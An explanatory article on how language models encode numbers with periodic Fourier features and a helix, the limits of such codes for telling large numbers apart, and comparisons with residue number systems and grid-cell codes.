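# How far periodic number features in language models can tell large numbers apart

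## Number tokens, circles and the helix

A language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues, turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers called an activation, which changes from layer to layer. Since 2023, researchers have worked out part of what these activations contain when the text is a number. A model represents a small whole number, such as the 37 in "37+45=", partly as a position on each of several circles. One circle repeats every 2 integers, so it separates odd numbers from even ones. Others repeat every 5, 10 or 100 integers. The activation also contains a rough measure of the number's size.

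A periodic code can tell numbers apart exactly over a short range, but it repeats, just as a clock shows the minute but not the day. In a language model, the code's range depends first on how the number enters the model, and then on the periods of the circles and the noise in the activations.

### How a number enters the model

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or strings of digits from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector, called an embedding, which the model learns in training. "37" and "38" are just two entries in the vocabulary, so any arithmetic relation between their embeddings has to come from training.

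A number piece is a token that holds all or part of a written number. Small integers fit in one piece, and those that do make up the tokenizer's single-token range. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives this range for three open models with six to eight billion parameters: 0 to 361 for GPT-J (counting tokens with a leading space), 0 to 557 for Pythia-6.9B and 0 to 999 for Llama 3.1 8B. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) covers the integers up to 520 for GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model.

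Odd end points such as 361 and 520 are by-products of byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair of symbols in a sample of text. A number therefore gets its own token only if it is common enough. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that GPT-3's tokenizer may have a token for 710 but none for 711. Scattered larger numbers can also have their own tokens, and Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* gives years such as 1945 as a likely case. The ranges above therefore show only unbroken runs, not every number with its own token.

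Llama 3 follows a tidier rule. It has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it cuts longer numbers from the left into threes, with whatever remains at the end:

- "123456" becomes "123" and "456"
- "1234" becomes "123" and "4"

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same three-digit scheme. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that the newer open GPT models do too, while the Qwen models split every number into single digits, so their single-token range ends at 9. The blog post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) calls the three-digit scheme consistent but probably harder to learn, because the model has to master a decimal system with 1,000 basic symbols instead of 10.

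Because numbers are cut from the left, the piece "123" stands for 123 tens in "1234", 123 hundreds in "12345" and 123 thousands in "123456". These models compute the activations at each position only from that position and earlier ones, so the activations at "123" are identical in all three cases. The value of the whole number can't be available before its last piece. Commas also change how a number is split because each comma is a separate token, so "1,037" yields the number pieces "1" and "037", whereas "1037" yields "103" and "7".

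### The residual stream and the logits

The models in question are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds two things to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream after layer l. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is already at the current position. GPT-J has 28 layers, and its residual stream vector has 4,096 entries. Because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, a pattern in the embedding can survive to much later layers, and researchers can look for the same pattern at many depths.

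After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A model that completes "37+45=" correctly gives its highest logit to the token "82". In the single-token range, the model chooses its answer from several hundred candidates, and its activations must hold enough detail to favour 82 over both 81 and 92.

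### From a clock face to a helix

A Fourier feature is a pair of directions in a model's activations that represents a number n as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). The period T is how much n must increase for the point to return to the same position, and the angle 2πn/T is the phase of n. When T is 10, the point moves like the tip of a hand on a clock face with ten marks, 0 to 9, advancing one mark per integer. For 37, the hand makes three full turns and stops at 7.

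This idea came from a very small network, a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It added two numbers modulo 113, that is, it gave the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Its embedding placed each input on circles, later parts combined the two angles into the angle of the sum, and the output matrix turned that angle into logits. The network relied on five frequencies. Performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted them, and improved slightly when they deleted the other 95%. The periods were values such as 113/14, about 8.1, which have nothing to do with decimal digits. Modular addition wraps round, so a circle is a natural shape for it.

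Zhou and colleagues found circles in ordinary addition too, even though ordinary addition does not wrap round. They fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, showed strong waves in the number embeddings at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The logits had waves of similar periods. The long waves raised the logits of all answers of about the right size, and the short waves raised those of answers with the right remainder, for instance even numbers when the sum was even. Embeddings from other pretrained models had similar patterns. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) later found that the 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were the same across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families.

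Kantamneni and Tegmark turned these observations into a formula. They model the residual stream on the token of a number a as

h = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number. C is a matrix whose nine columns give the direction and strength with which the model writes each value into the residual stream. With one circle and one straight line, the points for successive numbers trace a corkscrew. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalized helix when several circles share the line. To find C, they compressed the activations to 100 dimensions, fitted the nine values to them by linear regression and projected the result back to full size.

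For 37 the list is

B(37) = [37, −1, 0, −0.809, 0.588, −0.309, −0.951, −0.685, 0.729]

The first entry is the number itself. The remaining pairs are points on the four circles, at 180° for T = 2, 144° for T = 5, 252° for T = 10 and 133.2° for T = 100. On the circle of period 2, a whole number is always at 0° or 180°, so the sine is always zero, and the matching column of C in GPT-J has negligible size. In exact arithmetic, the circle of period 100 alone would determine the last two digits. The shorter periods help when there is noise, because neighbouring integers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100 but 36° apart on the circle of period 10.

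The four periods do not all rest on the same kind of evidence. In the activations of GPT-J after its first layer, 2, 5 and 10 stood out as peaks. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of the longer periods and included 100 partly because its wave was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The numbers they fitted as operands run from 0 to 99, which is exactly one turn of that circle. The fit on operands therefore cannot show by itself that 137 would land where 37 does. (Sums of two such operands go up to 198, nearly a second full turn.)

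The first entry of B(a) is the helix's magnitude component, which tracks approximate size and does not repeat. Subhash Kantamneni writes in a companion blog post that it was added because it is not clear how a model could decide which of two numbers is greater from Fourier features alone. The data supported the addition, since the numbers from 0 to 99 lie close to a straight line along the direction in which GPT-J's activations vary most. When the analysis is extended to 0 to 360, the line breaks sharply at 100. Three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different region of the activation space, even though each is still a single token, and applying a formula fitted on 0 to 99 to a = 137 is already an extrapolation.

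### Probes and patching

Most of the evidence on what such a code does comes from two kinds of experiment. One uses a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the last digit, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on numbers it was not trained on, the activations contain the quantity in a form the probe can read. The model may still not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what the presence of information proves.

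Probes also give a stricter test than peaks in a Fourier spectrum, which are necessary for a usable periodic code but do not guarantee one. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including word embeddings that predate large language models. Even a count of how often each number occurs in a body of text has these peaks. A linear probe did no better than chance at recovering a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from that count or from one type of network they trained themselves.

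Activation patching goes further by replacing an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run, or with a fitted version of it, and measuring how the output changes. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt a+b and on a second prompt with a different first number, then inserted the fitted helix for a into the second run. The more the logit of the original answer rose, the more of the information needed for addition the helix had preserved. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that such a result does not show how the model behaves on prompts outside the tested set. The addition helix was tested on operands from 0 to 99.

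### 37, 137 and 1,000,037

All four periods divide 100, so adding 100 to a number leaves its phase on every circle unchanged. Two different numbers are aliases if their phases are the same, or nearly the same, on every available circle. The table shows four numbers that the formula treats as aliases, along with the tokens Llama 3 receives for each when it is written without commas.

| Number | First entry of B(a) | Phases for T = 2, 5, 10, 100 | Pieces in Llama 3 |
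|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 180°, 144°, 252°, 133.2° | "37" |
| 137 | 137 | 180°, 144°, 252°, 133.2° | "137" |
| 1037 | 1,037 | 180°, 144°, 252°, 133.2° | "103", "7" |
| 1000037 | 1,000,037 | 180°, 144°, 252°, 133.2° | "100", "003", "7" |

Only the magnitude component of the formula separates 37 from 137. The two numbers are also different tokens in the model, and their embeddings may differ in ways that the formula leaves out.

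The formula cannot be applied directly to 1037, because the number has no single embedding. Its last piece, "7", has the right phases for T = 2, 5 and 10, because those depend only on the last digit. On the circle for T = 100, however, it is at 25.2° instead of the 133.2° that the formula gives for 1037. The numbers 1037, 1047 and 2137 all end in this same piece, and the information that distinguishes them is at an earlier position until attention moves it to the last one. Štefánik and colleagues looked for this information in the last piece's vector, using probes that read every piece of a long number from it.

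A model might represent each token of a long number with its own small helix, so the circles would never have to encode a large value. Or it might combine the tokens into one representation of the whole value. Even a crude magnitude component would then separate 37 from 1,000,037, but 1,000,037 and 1,000,137 would be harder to tell apart because they share all four phases and differ in size by one part in ten thousand. What keeps 37 and 137 apart inside a language model, and does it still work for 1,037 or 1,000,037?

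## What a set of periods can distinguish in theory

Two numbers have the same phase on a circle of period T only when their difference is a multiple of T. To have the same phases on several circles, they must differ by a multiple of every period. The smallest such difference is the least common multiple of the periods, which is the range of the code. Within any run of consecutive integers of that length, each number has a different set of phases, and after that the sets repeat.

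The least common multiple of the periods 2, 5 and 10 is 10. The circle of period 10 adds nothing to the range, because a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 already determine its last digit. The wave of period 2.5 in GPT-2-XL repeats every 5 on whole numbers, so it adds no range either. Only the circle of period 100 extends the range to 100, so numbers that differ by 100, such as 37 and 137, are still aliases.

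The least common multiple of the periods gives the range of numbers the code can distinguish only if the phases are exact. Noise also makes some numbers within that range hard to tell apart, and the closer together the code places them, the harder they are to distinguish. Figures without a named source in the rest of this section are calculated from the formulas, not measured in any model.

### Distances inside the range

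On a circle of radius 1, two numbers that differ by d are separated by the angle 2πd/T and lie at a straight-line distance of

2|sin(πd/T)|

Suppose the circles all have radius 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the total distance between two numbers as the square root of the sum of the squared distances for the individual circles. The equal radii are a simplification, but the right angles are a fair approximation, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the fitted Fourier features in GPT-J were mostly orthogonal.

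| Difference d | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | All four circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.62 | 0.19 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

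Two numbers that are further apart can have points that are closer together in the code. The point for 37 is almost four times as far from the point for 38 as from the point for 47. Every multiple of ten gives a smaller distance than any other difference. The largest distance for a multiple of ten is 2.00, for a difference of 50, and the smallest for any other difference is 2.24, for a difference of 2 or 98. Because 37 and 38 can be distinguishable in this code when 37 and 47 are not, the usual idea of resolution, a smallest difference below which values blur together, fits it badly.

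Suppose each of the eight circle coordinates receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a decoder chooses between the true number and one alternative by picking the nearer point. The decoder errs when the noise along the line from the true point to the other exceeds half the distance between them. For d = 2, half the distance is 1.12, or 5.6 standard deviations, and the decoder errs about once in 90 million trials. For d = 10, half the distance is 0.31, or about 1.5 standard deviations, and it errs 6.1% of the time. Each number has two such alternatives, one ten above and one ten below (counting round the circle), so the chance of mistaking it for one of them is about 12%. With a single alternative, the error rate is 0.16% for d = 20 and 50% for d = 100, which is no better than guessing.

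The noise level of 0.2 is arbitrary, and the error rates are very sensitive to it. Halving the noise cuts the 6.1% error rate to 0.1%, as does doubling the radius of the period-100 circle. The table assumes equal radii, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the fitted features in GPT-J grow in magnitude with their period. The real margin between 37 and 47 may therefore be larger, relative to the others, than the table suggests. It is still the smallest margin until the period-100 circle is about 3.7 times as large as the other three.

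True aliasing begins at a difference of ±100. Among smaller differences, ±10 is the hardest to distinguish, along with ±90, which is equivalent because 95 is only ten steps from 5 on a circle of 100. Whether this explains the errors of exactly 10 that appear in real addition can't be determined from these distances without examining the errors themselves.

### What the magnitude component has to do

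Beyond 100, only the helix's straight line can separate numbers that have the same phase on every circle. If the circles supply the last two digits, the line only has to show which hundred the number is in.

How well it can do so depends on its length. Take a line with a total length of 2, the diameter of one circle, and spread a range of numbers evenly along it. Under the same noise of 0.2, two numbers that differ by 100 fare as follows:

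| Numbers on the line | Distance for d = 100 | Chance of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 199 | 1.0 | 0.6% |
| 0 to 999 | 0.2 | 31% |
| 0 to 9,999 | 0.02 | 48% |

When the same line covers only 0 to 99, it easily separates 5 from 95, placing them at a distance of 1.8. It separates 37 from 47 by only 0.2, which raises their total distance from 0.62 to 0.65. A magnitude component therefore helps distinguish numbers that are far apart but is nearly useless for close ones.

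A longer line would help, but its length has to grow roughly in proportion to the range. Keeping neighbouring hundreds 0.62 apart, the margin that gave 6% errors, would take a length of about 5.6 for numbers up to 999, 61 for numbers up to 9,999 and 6,180 for numbers up to 999,999. Large lengths are a problem in language models because normalization layers rescale each activation vector to a standard size before the next step uses it. A very long component would leave everything else in the vector very small after rescaling. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for xVal, a hand-built encoding that multiplies one learned vector by the value of the number. xVal has to fit all inputs into the interval from −5 to 5 to stop normalization from interfering, which severely limits its range and precision.

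Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty. In the *Supporting Information* to their paper on how the brain encodes location, Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) discuss an earlier proposal to pair a code that has a single period with a signal that rises with the encoded quantity. In principle, the rising signal identifies the correct repetition, but over a large range its resolution is very low and the average error stays large. Sreenivasan and Fiete favour several different periods, chosen so that their combination does not repeat over a very large range.

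### One period for each digit

The most obvious period to add for a decimal system is 1,000. Adding it to the helix raises the range to 1,000 and puts 37 and 137 0.62 apart, the same as the distance between 37 and 47 on the circle of period 100.

A circle of period 1,000 would be a poor code by itself. Neighbouring integers are 0.36° apart on it, a distance of 0.006, and with noise of 0.2 a decoder would choose between them correctly barely more than half the time. The circle becomes useful when combined with the circles of period 10 and 100, which give the last two digits. If those digits are 37, only ten candidates are left, and they are 36° apart. Each further power of ten multiplies the range by ten and adds one more choice among ten candidates, again 36° apart. Six circles, with periods from 10 to 1,000,000, would cover every number of up to six digits.

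Neuroscientists call codes of this kind nested codes. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) showed that the resolution of such codes can grow exponentially with the number of elements, even when the individual elements are noisy, and Wei and colleagues (2015) compared the brain's code for space to a decimal number system. But Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018), in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, write that a nested code that uses its full capacity within its longest period becomes ambiguous just beyond it. The helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 is such a code, so it becomes ambiguous just past 100.

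The circle of period 100 gives each integer from 0 to 99 its own angle. For example, 37 is at 133.2°, 39 at 140.4° and 40 at 144°. This circle is easy to confuse with one for the tens digit, which would have only ten positions. On a tens-digit circle, all the integers from 30 to 39 would share the angle 108°, and 40 would be at 144°.

The two circles separate 37 and 47 by the same margin, 36°, but noise affects them differently near a change of decade. Suppose noise shifts the phase of 39 on the circle of period 100 by 5°, from 140.4° to 145.4°, which is in the range for the forties. A decoder that reads the tens digit from this circle and the last digit from the others will output 49. A better decoder uses the last digit to limit the candidates on this circle to numbers ending in 9. The closest are 29, 39 and 49, at 104.4°, 140.4° and 176.4°, so it outputs 39. This joint method tolerates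 errors of up to 18°, while reading the tens digit separately can fail after a shift of less than 4°. Noise of 0.2 corresponds to about 11°, which falls between these limits. On a tens-digit circle, the 5° shift would be harmless under either method.

In return, the circle of period 100 allows two-digit addition without carrying from the ones to the tens. To add 37 and 45, a network can add 0.37 of a turn to 0.45 of a turn and get 0.82 of a turn, the angle for 82. Kreitner and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying the encodings of two numbers component by component, as complex numbers, gives the encoding of their sum. On tens-digit circles, the angles for 3 and 4 add up to the angle for 7, and the network must still detect the carry from 7 + 5 to get the correct tens digit, 8.

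### Periods with no common factor

If range is all that matters, decimal periods are inefficient. No two of the periods 9, 10 and 11 share a common factor, so their combination of remainders repeats only every 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 numbers. The remainders are 1, 7 and 4 for 37, and 2, 7 and 5 for 137. The next number with the same remainders as 37 is 1,027.

A residue number system writes a number as a list of its remainders after division by several fixed divisors, called moduli. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that if no two moduli share a factor greater than 1, every integer from 0 to one less than their product has a unique list of remainders. Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues (2023), in *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation*, give the example of 20, which becomes 2, 0, 6 for the moduli 3, 5 and 7. Engineers use such systems in hardware because addition, subtraction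 and multiplication work on each remainder separately, with no carrying.

Some of the clearest work on the limits of these codes comes from studies of grid cells, which are neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex. A grid cell fires when the animal is at any corner of a triangular lattice covering the floor. Different cells have different lattice spacings, so together they encode position as a set of phases, one for each spacing. Rats forage over distances of 100 metres to a kilometre, and it was unclear how grid cells could encode position over that range when the spacings measured at the time were about 30 to 70 centimetres and the extrapolated maximum was 1 to 10 metres.

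In *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) treated the lattices as a residue number system and calculated its range along a line. If the periods are exact whole numbers, the range can be far larger than any of them. The moduli 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 give every integer from 0 to 1,007,759 a different set of remainders, and those for one million are 1, 10, 0, 9 and 11. A decimal code with about the same range needs a period of a million, while the longest period here is 19.

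Noise shortens the range over which the phases identify a unique position. In one example from Fiete and colleagues, the periods are 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 centimetres, and the exact phases do not repeat for 2,356 centimetres. At 108 centimetres, however, all three phases are within 1 centimetre of their starting values, so if they can be read only that precisely, the usable range is 108 centimetres. More periods make up for the loss. For 12 periods ranging from 30 to 74 centimetres, with each phase known only to a fifth of its period, the team calculated an unambiguous range of about 2,000 metres at a resolution of 6 centimetres.

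Vágó and Ujfalussy found that with only two periods, the range depends heavily on their exact ratio. A ratio of 3 to 2 is ambiguous after three of the shorter periods. The golden ratio, about 1.618, is the best choice, but values very close to it can be among the worst. The exact ratios matter less as the number of periods grows, and at realistic noise levels even randomly chosen periods come close to the best possible range. A network could get a long range without finely tuned periods if it had enough of them and they were not all divisors of the same small number, as the helix's are. Adding a circle of period 7 would extend the helix's range from 100 to 700 and place 37 and 137 at a distance of 1.56.

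### Why small phase errors cause large jumps

A comparison of two three-circle codes shows what the long range costs. All circles have radius 1.

| | Periods 10, 100, 1,000 | Periods 9, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1,000 | 990 |
| Distance between neighbouring integers | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| Smallest distance in the code | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Differences that give the smallest distance | 100, 900 | 450, 540 |
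| Result if 37 slips one place forward on the last circle | 137 | 577 |

A place here means a tenth of a turn on the circle of period 1,000 and an eleventh of a turn on the circle of period 11. The two codes cover almost the same range and need almost the same precision on the circle that tolerates the least error. Both come close to a limit that follows from counting. If each component of an encoding can take P distinguishable states, k components can represent at most P^k values, an argument Kreitner and colleagues use in a proof about multiplication. Three circles with about ten reliable positions each can therefore represent at most about a thousand numbers, whatever their periods are.

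The codes differ in how an error changes the answer. In the decimal code, each circle governs one scale, so a slip on the circle of period 100 changes the answer by about 10 and a slip on the circle of period 1,000 changes it by about 100. In the code with periods 9, 10 and 11, no circle corresponds to a scale. Every combination of remainders belongs to a number in the range, so changing one remainder by one gives a different number, which may be anywhere in that range. For example, 37 has remainders 1, 7 and 4. If its phase on the circle of period 11 moves towards 5 by slightly more than half a place, or about 16°, the nearest remainder becomes 5 and the answer becomes 577, the only number below 990 with remainders 1, 7 and 5.

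Fiete and colleagues describe the same effect for periods of 17, 18 and 19, where the phases 16, 16, 16 stand for position 16 and the nearby phases 16, 17, 18 stand for position 5,813. They conclude that, beyond short distances, closeness in the code is unrelated to closeness in space, and that no simple linear readout can recover a distance from the code. A residue code for numbers therefore makes it hard to tell which of two values is greater.

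Engineers who recover signals from remainders have worked out how much error a decoder can tolerate. *Towards Robustness in Residue Number Systems* (Xiao, Xia and Huo, 2016) reviews a guarantee for moduli that have no factors in common beyond their greatest common divisor. If every remainder error is smaller than a quarter of that divisor, the decoded number is off by no more than the largest remainder error. For periods of 10 and 100, the divisor is 10, so the guarantee covers errors below 2.5 units on each circle. For 9, 10 and 11, the divisor is 1 and the limit is a quarter of a unit, though a decoder that knows the answer is a whole number can round each remainder first and tolerate errors up to half a unit. *Multi-Stage Robust Chinese Remainder Theorem* (2013) showed that decoding in two stages, with the moduli sorted into groups, can sometimes raise the tolerance above a quarter of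 the divisor.

The larger the range of integers a decoder must cover, the less error it can tolerate in the remainders. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with the moduli 24 and 38. If each integer is plotted at the point whose coordinates are its two remainders, successive integers climb along a diagonal line, and a new parallel line begins whenever one remainder wraps round to zero. The decoder matches a noisy point to the nearest line. For integers below 48 there are three lines, far enough apart for the decoder to tolerate remainder errors of up to 3.5. For integers below 76 there are five lines, and the tolerance drops to 2.5. At the full range of 456, the least common multiple of the moduli, it is 0.5.

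A code that uses only a small part of its range can therefore correct errors. Fiete and colleagues take periods of 15, 17, 19 and 22 and an animal that never leaves the first 250 positions. Any two of the four phases are enough to locate it. If one phase slips by a single step, the four together give a position beyond 6,000. A jump that large would be damaging if the code used its full range, but here it reveals the error because the animal cannot be there. A decoder can then find the faulty phase by leaving out one phase at a time until the answer falls below 250.

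Sreenivasan and Fiete demonstrated this with the brightness values of a picture's pixels, which run from 0 to 255. They encoded each value as phases for 18 periods between 10 and 78, added noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of a turn, decoded the result and repeated the cycle 20 times. The picture stayed close to the original. A code with the same number of neurons, each responding to a single stretch of brightness values, left the picture badly degraded after 20 rounds. Most single-token ranges are similar in size, at several hundred integers, so a model with many suitable periods could in principle correct noise in its number tokens this way. The four decimal periods of the helix could not do this for 0 to 99, because only the circle of period 100 separates 37 from 47, so the other circles cannot correct an error in it.

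### What the number format allows

Activations contain rounding error as well as noise from the rest of the network, because computers store them with a limited number of digits. Language models often use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the scale, and seven for the binary digits after the leading 1. According to *ZipCCL* (2026), it is the most common format for training language models, and Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral use it, although some operations still run in the more precise 32-bit format.

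Neighbouring bfloat16 values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 (about 0.0039) apart, and the gaps are smaller closer to zero. On a circle with radius 1 and period 1,000, adding 1 to a number moves its point by 0.0063. Neighbouring numbers are hardest to tell apart at 45°, where the cosine and sine are both about 0.71 and each changes by only 0.0044. That is still more than the gap, so all 1,000 numbers get different pairs of stored values.

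At period 10,000, consecutive numbers no longer always round to different cosine–sine pairs in bfloat16. Near 45°, adding one to the number changes each coordinate by about 0.00044, a ninth of the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values, and the nine numbers from 1,246 to 1,254 all round to the same pair. Near angle zero, consecutive numbers still round to different pairs because the sine is close to zero, where bfloat16 values are much closer together. The resolution of a single pair with this period therefore varies from one to nine units, depending on the angle.

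Rounding is rarely the first limit on telling numbers apart. In the calculation for period 1,000, the rounding error is at most 0.002 per coordinate. This is a hundredth of the noise assumed earlier, which already makes neighbours on the circle almost indistinguishable. Rounding error can be larger in a real residual stream because each entry is a sum of many features. If an entry is between 8 and 16, the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values is 0.0625, so a contribution of 0.006 from one circle may be lost in that entry.

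In one documented case, bfloat16 disturbs periodic features that encode the positions of tokens rather than the values of numbers. Many language models mark position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the vectors that attention compares, through angles proportional to the position. In exact arithmetic, only the distance between two tokens affects the result, so adding a constant to every position should change nothing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, tested this with Llama-2-7B on 50 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The shift changed the attention pattern in bfloat16 but not in 32-bit precision. The deviation came mostly from the first token and grew with the length of the text.

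A vector with thousands of entries can be more precise than one pair of entries in several ways. The simplest is averaging. If a model spreads a circle evenly over the 4,096 entries of GPT-J's residual stream, and the rounding errors in those entries are independent, the combined reading is up to 64 times (the square root of 4,096) as precise as one from a single entry of the same size. A second way is to split a number's digits across entries. *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* (2019) explains that two bfloat16 numbers together carry 16 bits of precision and three carry 24, as many as the 32-bit format. A network would have to learn this technique, which programmers implement deliberately.

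The third way also helps against ordinary noise. A circle of period 100/3, about 33.3, repeats on whole numbers only at 100, so it leaves the helix's range unchanged. But it separates 37 and 47 by 108°, compared with 36° on the circle of period 100. Adding it to the helix's four circles raises the smallest distance in the code from 0.62 to 1.73. Under noise of 0.2, the chance of choosing wrongly between 37 and 47 falls from 6.1% to about 1 in 130,000. A second copy of the circle of period 100 would raise the smallest distance only to 0.87. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 relied on fractional periods of this kind, such as 113/14.

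Kymn and colleagues took the idea much further. For each modulus m, they encode a number as a long list of points on circles, choosing the frequencies at random from those that repeat every m steps. The lists for any two different remainders are then almost at right angles, so no two remainders are especially easy to confuse. They add the angles to combine the lists for several moduli into one list of the same length. With 4,096 points and two moduli, their decoder recovered numbers with at least 95% accuracy over a range of more than two million, and the range shrank only gradually as they added noise to the angles. Their list encoded only the number, whereas the residual stream at a number token also has to carry whatever else the model needs there.

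## Measuring the circles and their precision in single-token numbers

The calculations above assumed clean circles of equal size and only four periods. Researchers examine real models by running Fourier transforms over sets of number tokens and training probes on the vectors of single tokens.

### How a Fourier transform finds periods

Take the embeddings of 0 to N − 1 in order and follow a single entry, say the 500th. As the number goes up, the entry traces a jagged curve. The discrete Fourier transform multiplies this curve by a wave of a given period and adds up the products. If the curve and the wave rise and fall together, the products accumulate, and if not, they mostly cancel. Fu and colleagues write the transform for all entries at once:

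F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0 to N − 1

Here e(n) is the embedding of n, and ν is the frequency in turns per integer, so the period is 1/ν. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so the transform can detect a wave with any starting phase. The squared length of F(ν) is the power at that frequency.

Zhou and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the spectrum of 521 number embeddings from GPT-2-XL. Kantamneni and Tegmark found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J, using 360 numbers and averaging the spectra of all entries in the residual stream.

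Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. The four peaks in GPT-2-XL could therefore come from several separate circles or from one last-digit pattern with an uneven shape, and these can't be distinguished from the spectrum alone. A period of about 3.3 did appear in the outputs of the model's layers after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on multiplication.

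A standard Fourier transform over N numbers tests only the periods N, N/2, N/3 and so on. Kantamneni and Tegmark used 360 numbers because 360 has many divisors, so 2, 5 and 10 are all among the periods tested. When they added one more number, the peak at period 2 disappeared. With 361 numbers, the nearest period tested is 361/180, about 2.006, and a wave of that period drifts half a cycle out of step with the even-odd alternation over the whole range. For a pure alternation, this drift would lower the peak to 64% of its height, which explains a weaker peak better than a missing one. Kantamneni and Tegmark count this sensitivity as a limitation and call their Fourier analysis preliminary. They kept period 2 because later experiments showed that the model uses it.

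### Long periods, straight lines and the break at 100

Long periods are harder to interpret, because patterns that never repeat also produce long waves. The spectrum of a straight line is highest at the longest period, N, about half as high at N/2, and about a third as high at N/3. A sudden jump also produces long waves. GPT-J's activations contain both a nearly straight line from 0 to 99 and a jump at 100.

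Period 100 isn't on the list for 360 numbers either. The nearest periods are 90 and 120, so a true circle of period 100 would show up as power at those two, where the line and the jump also contribute. The large wave that helped persuade Kantamneni and Tegmark to include period 100 is therefore weaker evidence than the peaks at 2, 5 and 10. They also appeal to decimal numerals, but this is an assumption about the model rather than a measurement.

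Fitting the helix to the numbers from 0 to 99 avoids the break, but it makes the circle of period 100 hard to separate from the linear magnitude component. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the parts of the helix were at right angles with one notable exception, an overlap between the directions for the period-100 sine and the magnitude component. The short range may partly explain this overlap. Over one full turn, the correlation between n and sin(2πn/100) is −0.78, so a regression can partly substitute one for the other. Over two turns the correlation would weaken to −0.39, but the second turn lies beyond the break.

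They also tested whether the circle is smooth. They fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers from 0 to 99 that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 into the fitted space. Each landed roughly where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is good evidence that neighbouring numbers lie along a continuous curve. The test stopped at 99, so it couldn't show whether 103 returns to the same point on the circle as 3.

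In GPT-J, the measured distance between the activations for two numbers from 0 to 99 has a clear period of 10, but it also keeps growing up to the largest differences between the numbers, although more slowly than the differences themselves. Numbers that are 90 apart, such as 5 and 95, are therefore not close neighbours in this model, whereas four idealized circles alone would put 5 as close to 95 as to 15.

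More generally, N tokens cannot establish a period near or above N, because seeing a repeat requires comparing numbers a full period apart. Among 360 consecutive numbers, 260 pairs differ by 100, and 100 of those pairs fall on either side of the break at 100. The numbers from 0 to 99 contain no pairs that differ by 100. The same problem arises for a period of 1,000 in Llama 3, whose single-token numbers end at 999. One cannot tell from its embeddings whether a curve is a wave of that period or only matches one from 0 to 999.

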